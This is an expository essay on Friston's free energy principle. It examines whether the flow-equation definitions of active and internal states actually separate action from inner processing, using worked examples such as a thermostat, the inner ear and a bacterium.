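# Active states and internal states: does the free energy principle separate acting from thinking?

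## The free energy principle and its four kinds of states

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that stay distinct from their surroundings behave. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to cells, organisms and, in its most general form, anything that persists. According to the principle, such a thing behaves as if it were inferring the state of the world around it. To put this into equations, Friston and his co-workers sort every variable of the thing and its surroundings into four kinds: external, sensory, active and internal.

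The names "active states" and "internal states" suggest an answer to the older question of how to separate action from inner processing. When a bacterium swims away from a poison, or a person reaches for a cup, many things change at once, such as ion concentrations, protein shapes, firing rates and muscle lengths. Some of these changes look like action and others like inner processing, and biologists and psychologists mostly tell them apart by anatomy or common sense. If active states are the actions and internal states are the processing, then a mathematical definition would settle where one ends and the other begins. Whether it can do so depends on how the theory defines the two kinds of states.

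### Flow, fluctuations and direct influence

The theory treats the world as a list of variables that change over time. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write the change of all of them together as

x′ = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for the values of all the variables at one moment and x′ for how fast they are changing. The function f is the flow, the deterministic part of the change, so the same x always gives the same flow. The term ω stands for random fluctuations, such as the jostling of molecules. They are usually assumed to follow a bell curve and to be independent from one instant to the next, which is reasonable if they are much faster than the variables in x. If the fluctuations stayed at zero, their most likely value, the system would follow the flow. Because they vary, the equation gives only probabilities for where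 the system goes.

The flow has one component for each variable, and one variable directly influences another when it appears in the other's component. A made-up chain of three variables shows the idea:

- u′ = −u + noise
- v′ = u − v + noise
- w′ = v − w + noise

Since u appears in the equation for v but not in the equation for w, it influences v directly and w only through v, a little later. v does not influence u, and w influences neither of them. Sparse coupling is the free energy literature's term for the absence of certain direct influences, and the four-way division of states is based on it.

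### Pearl's Markov blanket

The other ingredient comes from statistics. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket, a set of variables that shields one part of a network of random variables from the rest. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, a critical history of the idea, give the smallest case, in which x₃ shields x₁ and x₂ from each other:

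p(x₁, x₂ | x₃) = p(x₁ | x₃) p(x₂ | x₃)

In words, someone who knows x₃ learns nothing more about x₁ from x₂. Suppose that rain wets a road and that a wet road makes cars skid. The road is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of days without rain, and a car has a 20% chance of skidding on a wet road and a 1% chance on a dry one. For someone who cannot see the road, the chance of a skid is about 18% if it rained and 3% if it did not. Once they see that the road is wet, the chance is 20% whether or not it rained. The state of the road is the Markov blanket between the rain and the skid.

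In a larger network, the blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and the other parents of its children. Bruineberg and colleagues draw a network of 20 variables in which one variable has a blanket of six, two of each kind. The blanket has to include the other parents because, once you know an effect, learning about one of its causes tells you something about the others. Suppose that a sprinkler can wet the road too. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but once you see that the road is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

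Pearl's networks contain no loops, whereas an organism and its surroundings influence each other continually. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) points out that the simple rule for identifying a blanket from the connections applies to networks without loops. The free energy principle requires further assumptions to infer statistical independence from missing influences.

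### The four kinds of states in a cell

The standard illustration is a single cell. The external states, η, are those of the nutrients, poisons and other cells around it, and the internal states, μ, are those of its interior chemistry. The blanket lies between them. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the blanket into sensory states, s, which belong to the cell's surface, and active states, a, which belong to structures such as actin filaments, protein fibres of the cell's skeleton that can move the membrane. Other examples differ in scale. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) uses a bacterium whose whip-like flagella belong to the blanket, and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) mentions the sensory receptors and muscles that bound the nervous system.

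In the version of the rule that Friston and colleagues give in 2022, each kind of state may directly influence the following kinds (published versions differ in detail):

- external η → external, sensory
- sensory s → external, sensory, active, internal
- active a → external, sensory, active, internal
- internal μ → active, internal

Four of the sixteen possible arrows are missing. External states cannot directly influence active or internal states, and internal states cannot directly influence sensory or external states. The remaining arrows still allow a loop. For example, a poison binds to a receptor, the receptor sets off a reaction inside the cell, the reaction rearranges the actin filaments, and the cell moves away from the poison. The same loop could run if the blanket were not divided into sensory and active states. Friston and colleagues divide it because four is the smallest number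 of kinds that allows one-way influence across the blanket, so that a receptor can affect the cell's interior without the interior directly affecting the receptor.

Actin filaments count as active states because of what they can directly influence and what can directly influence them, not because of where they are. They lie beneath the membrane, so in the everyday sense they are inside the cell. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) draws a bacillus with no direct arrow from active to external states, so the filaments can affect the world only through the surface above them. Friston and colleagues accept that an organism can therefore act through its sense organs, and note that muscles and secretory organs commonly lie under a sensory surface such as skin.

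Two collective terms are common in the literature. A particle is the bounded thing itself, made up of its internal, active and sensory states. It can be any size, so a person is a particle too. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that the theory needed a word for the thing alone because "system" already meant the thing plus its environment. The autonomous states are the active and internal states together. They are autonomous only in the sense that external states do not influence them directly, though they still do so indirectly through the sensory states.

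The same kinds of states, then, can directly influence both active and internal states. Of the two, only active states may directly change sensory or external states. If the partition separates acting from thinking at all, it does so through this difference.

### Variational free energy

So far the partition describes only which states influence which. Inference comes in when the internal states are interpreted as representing a probability distribution over external states, written q(η). Ramstead and colleagues call this distribution a belief, but stress that they mean the word only in its statistical sense. The concentration of some molecule in a cell could encode a belief about the amount of poison nearby without the cell holding any proposition to be true.

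The quantity that a good belief keeps low starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of what the particle senses, −ln p(s). Improbable sensations have high surprisal. To calculate it one would have to add up every external situation that could have produced the sensation, which is rarely practical. Variational free energy is a substitute that is easier to compute. It is never smaller than the surprisal, and the gap closes as q approaches the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. It splits into two parts:

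F = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, the distribution before the sensation. Accuracy is the average log-probability of the sensation under the belief. A belief therefore has low free energy if it makes the sensation likely while staying as close to the prior as it can. Friston and colleagues use all the particle's states where this simple version uses only the sensory ones, but the split into complexity and accuracy is the same.

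As an example with invented numbers, suppose a poison is near a bacterium 20% of the time. A receptor for the poison is full 80% of the time when the poison is near and 10% of the time when it is not. The receptor is now full. The overall probability of this is 0.24, so its surprisal is 1.43, using natural logarithms.

| Belief that the poison is near | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
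| 20% (the prior) | 0 | −1.89 | 1.89 |
| 67% (Bayes' rule) | 0.51 | −0.92 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.83 |

Keeping the prior adds no complexity but fits the full receptor poorly. Certainty fits it best but adds too much complexity because it is so far from the prior. Free energy is lowest for the belief given by Bayes' rule, where it equals the surprisal.

The bacterium can also lower free energy by changing its sensation. Suppose that the belief stays at 20% and the bacterium swims until the receptor empties. Complexity is still zero because the belief has not changed, but free energy falls from 1.89 to 0.41 because the belief makes an empty receptor likely. *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes this as a general pattern, in which action can lower free energy only by making predictions more accurate. Since changing the belief and changing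 the sensation can both lower free energy, free energy alone can't be used to tell which variables are active and which are internal, and the arrows are needed to make that distinction first.

### How active states came to mean action

The free energy principle predates this partition. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, divides its history into two phases. The first, from 2006, rested on an informal argument that a living thing has to keep its states within a narrow range but cannot compute how widely they are spread, so it lowers free energy as a workable proxy. Some of Friston's papers from those years used Markov blankets, but according to Bruineberg and colleagues, they served their ordinary statistical purpose of showing which variables a calculation could ignore.

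In the second phase, the blanket became a boundary between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues trace this use to a 2012 paper by Friston and the physicist Ping Ao and to *Life as we know it* (2013). Another 2012 paper, *A Free Energy Principle for Biological Systems*, already lists internal, external and active states among its variables. *Life as we know it* has all four kinds of states and a simulated "primordial soup" in which Friston identifies a cell-like cluster surrounded by a blanket. Critics have since disputed whether such a blanket is a feature of the organism or only of a model of it.

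Readers took active states for action and internal states for thought because the founding papers encouraged them to. In the 2013 paper, a table of definitions describes active states as "an agent's action" and sensory states as the agent's sensations, and the caption to a diagram of the brain matches the self-organisation of internal states to perception. *Knowing one's place* (2015) offers "actuator" as another name for active states, a word engineers use for motors and valves. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) compares the arrangement with the cycle of action and perception from cognitive science. Philosophers went further. In 2017 Jakob Hohwy, quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, wrote of active states that drive action, and defined internalism about the mind as the view that all perceptual and cognitive processing happens within the Markov blanket.

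Friston and colleagues are more cautious in 2022. They say the names come from earlier literature, where the usual examples were living things that sense and act, and that internal states "will look as if they are concerned purely with inference" because they do not directly influence anything outside. This caution matters because the partition resembles an older kind of model but works differently. Bruineberg and colleagues compare it with models of the sensorimotor loop, which also have four parts: a world, sensors, a controller and actuators. A modeller who draws such a loop for a robot knows which parts are the motors before drawing the arrows that show what influences what. In Friston's partition, any variable with the right pattern of arrows counts as active, whether or not anyone would call its changes an action.

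## The rule that separates active states from internal states

### The four flow equations

The arrows between the four kinds of states show where each kind may send its influence. Most papers write the same rule from the receiving end, by listing the variables that may appear in each flow. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, give it as four equations:

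- η′ = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η
- s′ = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s
- a′ = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a
- μ′ = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ

Each letter can stand for many variables, so a brain with a million internal variables would have a million components in f_μ. The brackets list the states each flow may depend on. Internal states are missing from the first two brackets and external states from the last two. The four fluctuation terms must also be independent, because otherwise a single random shock could affect internal and external states at once and link them even though neither directly influences the other.

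Other authors use the same rule. Ramstead and colleagues give the same equations, and *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) applies the rule to artificial neural networks. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), written for engineers, keeps the rule but calls active states "control states".

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues use the derivative ∂f_u/∂x_v to define whether a variable v "appears" in the flow of u. This derivative measures how much the flow of u changes if v changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If it is zero everywhere, v does not directly influence u, even if the formula contains v in terms that cancel out.

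The brackets list the states that may influence a flow, but the flow need not depend on all of them. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* says explicitly that the structure remains if an influence disappears (for example, if sensory states stop influencing active states), but not if a forbidden one is added.

The brackets for active and internal states are identical, so only what a variable influences can separate the two kinds. If external states do not directly influence a variable of the particle, but the variable directly influences an external or sensory state, it cannot be internal. If it directly influences neither, it can be internal or active, because active states may do everything that internal states may do. The equations can therefore rule out the label "internal" for a variable, but they never rule out "active", except that the particle must have some internal states.

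### Definitions that require an influence

Some papers also define active states in words, and these definitions tend to be stricter than the equations. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) divides the boundary between inside and outside into active and sensory variables. Active variables directly influence external variables but are not directly influenced by them. Sensory variables directly influence internal variables but are not directly influenced by them. (The paper applies these definitions to paths instead of momentary states, which makes no difference here.) This wording requires an active state to influence external states, whereas the same four equations that follow only allow it to.

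The brain's control of the inner ear shows where the two come apart. Nerve fibres run from the brainstem to the outer hair cells, which amplify faint sounds, and activity in these fibres turns the amplification down. Let η be the sound outside, s the response of the ear, μ the state of the brain and g the strength of the control. In a much simplified form, without the noise terms:

- s′ = −s + (1 − g)η
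- g′ = −g + μ

The control g influences the ear's response but not the sound, since turning down your hearing does not make the room quieter. Under the four equations, g must be active. It can't be internal because it influences a sensory state, and it can't be sensory because an internal state influences it. The verbal definition printed above the equations gives g no label. Under that definition, g isn't active because it doesn't directly influence anything external, and it isn't sensory because the brain influences it.

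The same problem arises with the literature's standard example of active states, the actin filaments of a bacillus. Read literally, the verbal definition would exclude them if they affect the outside world only through the cell's surface.

Ramstead and colleagues require even more: active states must affect external states and be affected by internal states. If a light-sensitive cell directly drives a simple animal's muscle, and the muscle receives no other signal, the muscle fails this definition because no internal state affects it, even though it moves the animal. It still counts as active under Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's definition, which doesn't specify what drives an active variable.

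### Definitions based on position in a network

A different approach starts from Pearl's networks. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, puts Pearl's blanket of parents, children and co-parents (the children's other parents) around a set of internal states. Blanket variables that are children of external states are sensory, and the rest are active. The procedure is mechanical once someone has chosen the internal states. If a matrix A records which variables influence which, with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 for each missing one, then the matrix

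B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

picks out the children, parents and co-parents of any variable. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, which reverses the arrows.)

For the ear, the network definition agrees with the four equations. The control g belongs to the blanket because it is a child of a brain variable, and it is active because it is not a child of the sound. But Friston's text does not use this definition consistently. Two sentences later, it describes active states as states that internal states cause and that influence external states, which is close to the stricter wording of Ramstead and colleagues.

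The network definition also differs from the equations in requiring a blanket variable to be close to the interior, as a parent, child or co-parent of an internal variable. Suppose a nerve signal tenses a muscle, which moves a bone, which moves a cup, and we ignore the cup pushing back. If the nerve signal is the last internal variable, the muscle is its child and belongs to the blanket. The bone has none of these relations to an internal variable, so it is external. The four equations would also allow the bone to be a second active state of a slightly larger particle.

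*Markov Blankets in the Brain* uses the same network but divides the blanket differently. Parents of internal states are sensory, while children and co-parents are active. This conflicts with the paper's own equations in some cases. Suppose that a light-sensitive cell and the internal states both influence a muscle, but the cell doesn't directly influence the internal states. The cell is then a co-parent, so it counts as active. But light directly influences the cell, and in the equations, external states don't directly influence active ones. Friston's version avoids the conflict because it counts the cell as sensory, since the cell is a child of an external state.

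The definitions agree about a simple loop in which the world influences a sensor, the sensor influences the interior, the interior influences an actuator and the actuator influences the world. They disagree once the wiring is slightly more complicated, as it is in most animals. The four equations are the most permissive of the definitions compared here, and the theory's later mathematics uses them, so it makes sense to ask how much they determine on their own.

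### A thermostat with five variables

A thermostat is a convenient test. Let η be the temperature of a room, s the reading of the thermostat's sensor, μ1 and μ2 two successive voltages in its circuit, and a the output of the heater, which for this purpose is part of the thermostat. Each is measured as a difference from its usual value. Leaving out the noise again, the equations are:

- η′ = −η + a
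- s′ = −s + η
- μ1′ = −μ1 + s
- μ2′ = −μ2 + μ1
- a′ = −a − μ2

The first term in each equation pulls the variable back towards its usual value, and the second is the influence of one other variable. Together these influences form a ring:

η → s → μ1 → μ2 → a → η

If the room gets too warm, the sensor reading rises, then the two voltages rise, and the heater's output falls because of the minus sign in front of μ2. After a disturbance, the five variables oscillate before settling at zero.

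The thermostat is the particle, so the room is external. The obvious labels for the other variables follow from the ring:

| Variable | Directly influences | Label |
|---|---|---|
| η, room temperature | s | external |
| s, sensor reading | μ1 | sensory |
| μ1, first voltage | μ2 | internal |
| μ2, second voltage | a | internal |
| a, heater output | η | active |

The sensor has to be a sensory state because the room influences it. The heater cannot be an internal state because it influences the room. The two voltages can be internal states because they influence neither the room nor the sensor.

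But the second voltage can equally be classified as active. Its equation contains only μ2 and μ1, and both may appear in the flow of an active state. It influences only the heater, which is also active, and active states may influence each other. The first voltage is then the only internal state. It influences only μ2, which is also permitted, so all four flow equations still hold.

The first voltage can instead be classified as active, because it depends on the sensor and influences μ2, and an active state may do both. That leaves μ2 as the only internal state, between two active ones.

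Both voltages cannot be active at once, because the thermostat would have no internal states left. Friston and colleagues, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, define a particle as having at least one. So if the particle and its sensory state stay fixed, there are three valid partitions:

| Active | Internal |
|---|---|
| a | μ1, μ2 |
| μ2, a | μ1 |
| μ1, a | μ2 |

The thermostat behaves the same way under all three partitions, since its equations have not changed. But the theory interprets internal states as encoding a belief about the outside, so which voltages encode the thermostat's "belief" about the room depends on the partition.

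The same argument works for any particle. Suppose the sensory states are fixed and k of the particle's other variables have no direct influence on external or sensory states. Each of these k variables can be active or internal, whatever the others are, because the equations permit every influence between active and internal states. This gives 2^k combinations, all of them valid except the one that leaves no internal states. With 10 such variables there are 1,023 valid partitions, and with 20 there are more than a million.

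The number of possible partitions depends on whether the sensory state is fixed. Friston's network definition fixes it by counting a blanket variable as sensory only if an external state directly influences it. The four equations allow this influence but don't require it, so two further partitions of the thermostat also satisfy them. In one, μ1 is sensory along with s, which leaves μ2 internal and a active. In the other, the heater is sensory, μ2 is active and μ1 is internal. The heater is an odd sensory state, because nothing outside the thermostat directly influences it.

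### Keeping the active set as small as possible

Two of the stricter definitions give the thermostat the obvious labels. Under Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's wording, μ2 cannot be active because it has no direct influence on the room. μ1 also cannot join the boundary and leave μ2 as the only internal state, because the sensor would then no longer directly influence anything internal and so would stop being sensory. But this wording leaves the control of the inner ear without a label.

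The network definition reaches the same result in another way. If μ1 is the only internal state, its blanket consists of s and μ2, and the heater is no longer part of the thermostat. If μ2 is the only internal state, its blanket consists of μ1 and a, and the sensor is no longer part of the thermostat. The particle stays the same only if both voltages are internal. But this doesn't hold in general. If an added wire lets μ1 also influence the heater directly, the blanket of μ1 alone becomes s, μ2 and a. The particle is then complete, with μ2 as an active state.

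The convention of keeping the active set as small as possible gives a unique answer in all these cases. Once the particle and its sensory states are fixed, each of the particle's other variables is active if it directly influences an external or sensory state, and internal if it does not. In the thermostat, only the heater is active, with or without the extra wire. The control of the inner ear is also active, because it influences a sensory state.

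Making the active set as small as possible always gives a unique answer. Under the equations, every variable that influences external or sensory states must be active. All the others can be internal, because they influence only active and internal states. Making the active set as large as possible would not give a unique answer. In the thermostat, either μ1 or μ2 could be the last remaining internal state.

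None of the definitions compared above includes this convention. The closest is in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, where Friston and colleagues define active states as the minimal set that makes the internal states statistically independent of everything else. This definition assumes that the internal states have already been chosen, so it explains how to find the smallest boundary around a given interior, but not how to divide a given particle into interior and boundary. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, also starts from a chosen set of variables and defines a Markov blanket as the minimal set that separates them from the rest. It applies minimality to the whole blanket rather than to the active states alone.

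Friston's 2019 monograph describes a procedure for dividing a system into particles, calls it one of many, and notes that any system has a large number of possible partitions. The term "particular partition" is partly a pun on this. In the monograph's examples, the person running the procedure specifies how many internal states to look for. The remark about many partitions mainly concerns where one particle ends and the next begins, but the thermostat example shows that a choice remains even after everyone has agreed on the particle.

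The convention might also not suit the theory. In a footnote to their 2022 derivation, Friston and colleagues limit the straightforward use of the free energy principle to particles whose active states and internal states each outnumber their sensory states. A particle might have 10 sensory states, 8 variables that directly influence the outside and 40 that do not. The smallest active set would then have only 8 members, too few to outnumber the sensory states. Calling three of the other 40 variables active would satisfy the condition, with 11 active and 37 internal states. The thermostat is too small to meet the condition under any of its three partitions, so it can illustrate only the labelling rule, not the inference that the theory builds on that rule.

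I think the convention is still the best way to read the distinction, because it makes "active" mean something definite.

The rule defines an active state as a variable whose changes directly affect the sensors or the outside world, and an internal state as one whose changes reach them only through something else. Without this rule, the label "active" can apply to almost any variable inside the particle.

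### What the rule leaves out

Even with the convention, the line between active and internal states depends only on which variables directly influence which, not on what the influence achieves. Suppose the minus sign in the heater's equation becomes a plus, so that a′ = −a + μ2. The heater now runs harder as the room gets warmer, and the room no longer returns to its usual temperature. The device is useless as a thermostat, but every label stays the same because each variable still directly influences the same variables as before.

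Choice and intention are also irrelevant to whether a state is active. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) gives the example of a rock, which has no active states and is therefore inert in the theory's terms. A radioactive rock does have active states, because what happens inside it affects its surroundings, even though it doesn't choose to emit radiation.

Friston even applies the labels to the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid. The third variable does not appear in the equation for the first. Because of this one missing arrow, Friston treats the first variable as active, the second as sensory and the third as external. In Lorenz's model, the first variable is the speed at which the fluid turns over. (This version has no internal states, so it would not count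 as a particle under the 2022 definition.)

Computation is not part of the rule either. The two voltages in the thermostat only pass on a delayed and smoothed copy of the sensor reading, yet they can be internal states just as the variables of a brain can. Active states can also carry out computation, because f_a can be any function of sensory, active and internal states, however complicated. If a single variable described a robot component that both worked out the best route and drove the wheels, that variable would be active.

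Finally, the four equations do not determine which side of the blanket is the agent. Swapping external with internal states, and sensory with active states, gives the same four equations in a different order. The room can be the internal state of a particle whose sensory state is the heater, whose active state is the thermostat's sensor, and whose external states are the two voltages. The heater's output counts as the thermostat's action only after someone decides that the thermostat is the thing of interest.

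## What active and internal states do in the theory

The four flow equations sort variables only by what influences what. The names "active" and "internal" could still fit acting and thinking if the two kinds of states behaved differently, with internal states forming beliefs about the world and active states changing it. The theory's main result, the free energy lemma, describes how both kinds behave. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, by Friston and colleagues, derives the lemma for paths.

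### The free energy lemma

A particle's sensory and active paths over some period together form a complete record, b, of what happened at its boundary. Given b, some internal paths are more probable than others, and the most likely one is the path that the internal states take when their random fluctuations stay at zero. External paths also differ in probability given b, and their distribution, p(η | b), is what an ideal statistician would believe about the outside after seeing only the boundary.

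Suppose that no two boundary records have the same most likely internal path, which means the mapping from records to these paths is injective. Anyone who knew the internal path could then work out the record, and from the record the distribution over external paths. The internal path encodes that distribution as the height of a column of mercury encodes temperature. If two records had the same internal path but implied different distributions over external paths, the internal path could not encode both. The encoded distribution is the particle's belief, written q_μ(η).

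The free energy of a boundary record and an internal path has three parts:

F(b, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − ln p(μ | b) − ln p(b)

D is the divergence between two distributions, which is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. For the most likely internal path, the first part is zero because of how we defined the belief. The second part is as small as it can be, since no other internal path is more probable. The third does not depend on the internal path. So the most likely internal path also has the lowest free energy.

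This does not yet cover action, because the record b already includes the active path. To include action, we fix only the sensory path and look for the most likely active and internal paths together. The last part of the sum then splits into −ln p(a | s) and −ln p(s), and the most likely pair of paths again gives the lowest total. Each sensory path must also have its own most likely internal path, or the internal path would no longer determine what the particle believes. Ramstead and colleagues state the path version of the principle in this joint form. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* proves a similar result for the average active and internal states at a single moment, although critics dispute how far such averages describe the actual flow.

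The most likely active and internal paths minimise the same free energy. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues write equations of the same form for the flows of active and internal states. Each flow has one part that reduces free energy and another that circulates without changing it. Both kinds of states settle near their most likely values when sensory states change slowly, but when sensory states change quickly, those values keep shifting and both kinds of states keep following them.

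The result is less mysterious in the simplest case, where all the variables follow bell curves. With one sensory and one active state, both measured from their averages, *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* gives the active value with the lowest free energy as

a = (covariance of a and s ÷ variance of s) × s

The optimal action for each sensory reading lies on the straight line that a statistician would fit to past active values plotted against past sensory values. If the active state has usually been about −0.5 times the sensory reading, the optimal action at a reading of 4 is −2. The "optimal" action is therefore the particle's usual response, whether or not that response benefits the particle.

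The same paper simulates a system with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, starting from an improbable sensory state. The circulating part of the flow at first moves the active state away from the optimal value, and only later does the active state turn back towards it. Free energy predicts where the active state goes on average, but a single stretch of behaviour can look quite different from that average.

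### Accuracy and complexity

The lemma does leave one difference between the two kinds of states. Of the two parts of free energy, complexity compares the belief q_μ(η) with the prior p(η), and neither distribution contains the active states. If one kind of state changes slightly while everything else stays the same, free energy changes as follows:

- internal: ∂F/∂μ = ∂(complexity)/∂μ − ∂(accuracy)/∂μ
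- active: ∂F/∂a = −∂(accuracy)/∂a

Active states can lower free energy only by making what the particle senses fit its belief better. Internal states can improve the fit too, but by changing the belief, which also changes complexity. Friston and colleagues point out this difference in the path formulation, and it is the closest thing in the lemma to separate roles for the two kinds of states.

The difference concerns only direct effects. When a bacterium swims away from a poison, its receptors empty, its internal chemistry responds, and its belief moves back towards the prior. The swimming therefore lowers complexity, but slightly later and through the internal states. This may be why *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* describes complexity more loosely, as a function of the autonomous states, which include the active ones. The belief in its formula still depends only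 on internal states.

Active states can also be driven by quantities they cannot directly change. In the full equations of that paper, the circulating part of the flow can couple active states to internal ones. The flow of an active state may then depend on how free energy, including its complexity term, would change if the internal states changed. A muscle can therefore respond to a belief's complexity even though its contraction cannot directly alter that complexity.

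The thermostat suggests that this difference doesn't show that the line between active and internal states is in the right place. Its second voltage can change complexity if we label it internal but not if we label it active, and both labels fit the same circuit. The same argument works for devices large enough for the theory's account of inference to apply. The theory assigns beliefs to internal states by definition, and Friston and colleagues say that they define the belief "stipulatively". It follows from this definition that only internal states can change complexity, so this difference can't be independent evidence that the line is in the right place.

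### Types of particle

Friston and colleagues also divide particles into types, some of which are closer to what people mean by an agent. A particle is active if it has any active states and inert if it has none. This requirement is easy to meet. A thermostat counts as active because of its heater, and a radioactive stone because of its radiation.

The theory also distinguishes dissipative particles, whose states are affected by random fluctuations, from conservative particles, in which these fluctuations are absent or small enough to ignore. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls conservative particles precise and compares them to massive bodies. If we know a conservative particle's starting point and sensory path, we also know its active and internal paths. This does not separate acting from thinking, because active and internal states become predictable together.

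Active states directly influence internal states in an ordinary particle but not in a strange one, so the flow of the internal states is f_μ(s, a, μ) in the first case and f_μ(s, μ) in the second. In a strange particle, then, neither the particle's own actions nor the outside world directly influences the internal states, and only the sensory states can carry information about either.

This is why a strange particle has to infer what it is doing. Its internal path can encode only what the sensory path reveals, so its belief becomes q_μ(η, a), a joint distribution over external and active paths. When everything in your field of view shifts left, either the scene has moved left or your eye has turned right, and your brain has to work out which. If you press gently on the side of your eyeball, the world seems to jump because your brain attributes the shift to the scene, even though your eye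 moved.

Here the theory separates an act from a belief about the act. The eye's movement is an active path, and the belief that the eye has moved belongs to the internal path. Either can occur without the other. This separation is closer to the everyday distinction between doing something and thinking about doing it than anything in the four flow equations. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa build on it in their account of metacognitive particles, which have beliefs about their own beliefs.

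In their abstract, Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour" and credit them with apparent agency. But the missing influence alone is not enough for agency. In the thermostat's equations, the heater's output directly influences only the room, not the two voltages. Judged by its wiring, the thermostat is therefore a strange particle. It stays strange if we reclassify the second voltage as active, because the first voltage depends only on the sensor. If we reclassify the first voltage instead, the thermostat becomes ordinary, because the first voltage directly influences the second. Whether a particle is strange can therefore depend on where we draw the line between active and internal states, so strangeness can't justify that line.

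### Expected free energy and planning

Variational free energy scores a particle's states against sensations it already has, but a choice between courses of action depends on sensations that haven't arrived yet. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020) gives an informal argument for extending the theory to such choices. Active states depend on internal states but not directly on external ones, so a particle looks as if it acts on its beliefs about the world. If it also acts skilfully, it looks as if it is avoiding the surprisal its actions would lead to. It would then appear to have beliefs about the consequences of its actions, and so about the future.

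The quantity that scores a possible course of action is its expected free energy, G. One common form is

G(a) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between the external states the particle expects if it takes the action and those that are usual for it. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what it would sense, given the external states. An action has low expected free energy if it leads to familiar circumstances in which the senses are informative.

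In the earlier example, the bacterium with the full receptor puts the probability that the poison is near at 67%, up from the usual 20%. The receptor is as reliable as before. Suppose a short swim would bring the probability back down to 20% and a long swim to 1%.

| Action | Chance that the poison is near | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 67% | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
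| Short swim | 20% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Long swim | 1% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The short swim has the lowest score. The long swim would be safer but scores worse, because risk here measures departure from what is usual, and this bacterium is rarely in a place with almost no poison. Researchers who build simulated agents commonly replace the usual states with preferred ones, so that risk measures how far an outcome is from what they want the agent to achieve. If the bacterium preferred places with almost no poison, the long swim could score best.

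The expected free energy G scores active paths using beliefs about what would happen after each action. The theory places beliefs in internal states, so any comparison of options takes place there. Friston and colleagues therefore distinguish control from planning. A particle can exert control if its active states respond suitably to what it senses, even if nothing inside it represents the alternatives. Planning requires beliefs about the particle's own future actions, which the theory attributes to strange particles. G can then act as a prior over those actions, so that the particle expects itself to do whatever has a low G. A generalised free energy scores the particle's beliefs about external and active paths together.

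### Whether each kind of state minimises its own quantity

Some accounts hold that active and internal states minimise different quantities. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* says that internal states minimise variational free energy, which concerns past and present sensations, while active states minimise expected free energy, which concerns the future. Ramstead and colleagues likewise associate variational free energy with internal paths and expected free energy with active paths. If each kind of state minimised its own quantity, that would support the names "thinking" and "acting" better than a difference in accuracy and complexity can.

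But in the lemma, active paths also minimise variational free energy. The same muscle movement can fit both descriptions because they start from different information. If we know the sensory path, the most likely active and internal paths minimise variational free energy. If we don't yet know it, we have to average over the sensations that might follow, and under further assumptions the most likely active path minimises expected free energy. Expected free energy also applies to internal states, since *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* identifies policies, the courses of action that an agent chooses between, with paths of autonomous states, which include both active and internal states.

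Expected free energy may not be needed. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026; first posted in 2025) models both perception and action as minimizing a single divergence. The agent has a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which unseen states follow one another step by step and produce observations. Kenny treats future states and observations as unknowns, just like the past states the agent has to infer. The agent looks for the distribution over all these unknowns that diverges least from its model, subject to constraints.

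For perception, this divergence is the same as variational free energy. For action, it differs from a version of expected free energy by an entropy regulariser, a term that depends on how spread out the agent's predictions are. Kenny notes that the active inference literature has not used that version. The model does not need separate variables for actions, because each state can include a tag for the action under way.

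This weakens the argument that acting and perceiving must minimise different quantities. It doesn't show that active and internal states are the same, because the tags belong to the agent's model of the world, not to a partition of the agent itself. In Kenny's account of how the body carries out a prediction, the two kinds of state still differ physically. The brain predicts sensations from the muscles and organs, and reflexes then contract muscles or release hormones until the sensations match. The prediction is internal and the contraction is active, though the same mathematical criterion covers both.

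### What "as if" means

The free energy literature usually says that particles behave as if they were inferring, and the definitions give a reason for this caution. An outside observer can detect a variable only if it affects something outside, such as a measuring instrument. Internal states by definition have no direct influence on anything external, so the observer sees only the boundary. Friston and colleagues conclude that internal dynamics can look like inference but that nobody outside could confirm that they are. Putting an electrode in a neuron doesn't solve the problem. If the neuron directly influences the electrode, and the electrode is external, then the neuron is no longer an internal state under the four flow equations.

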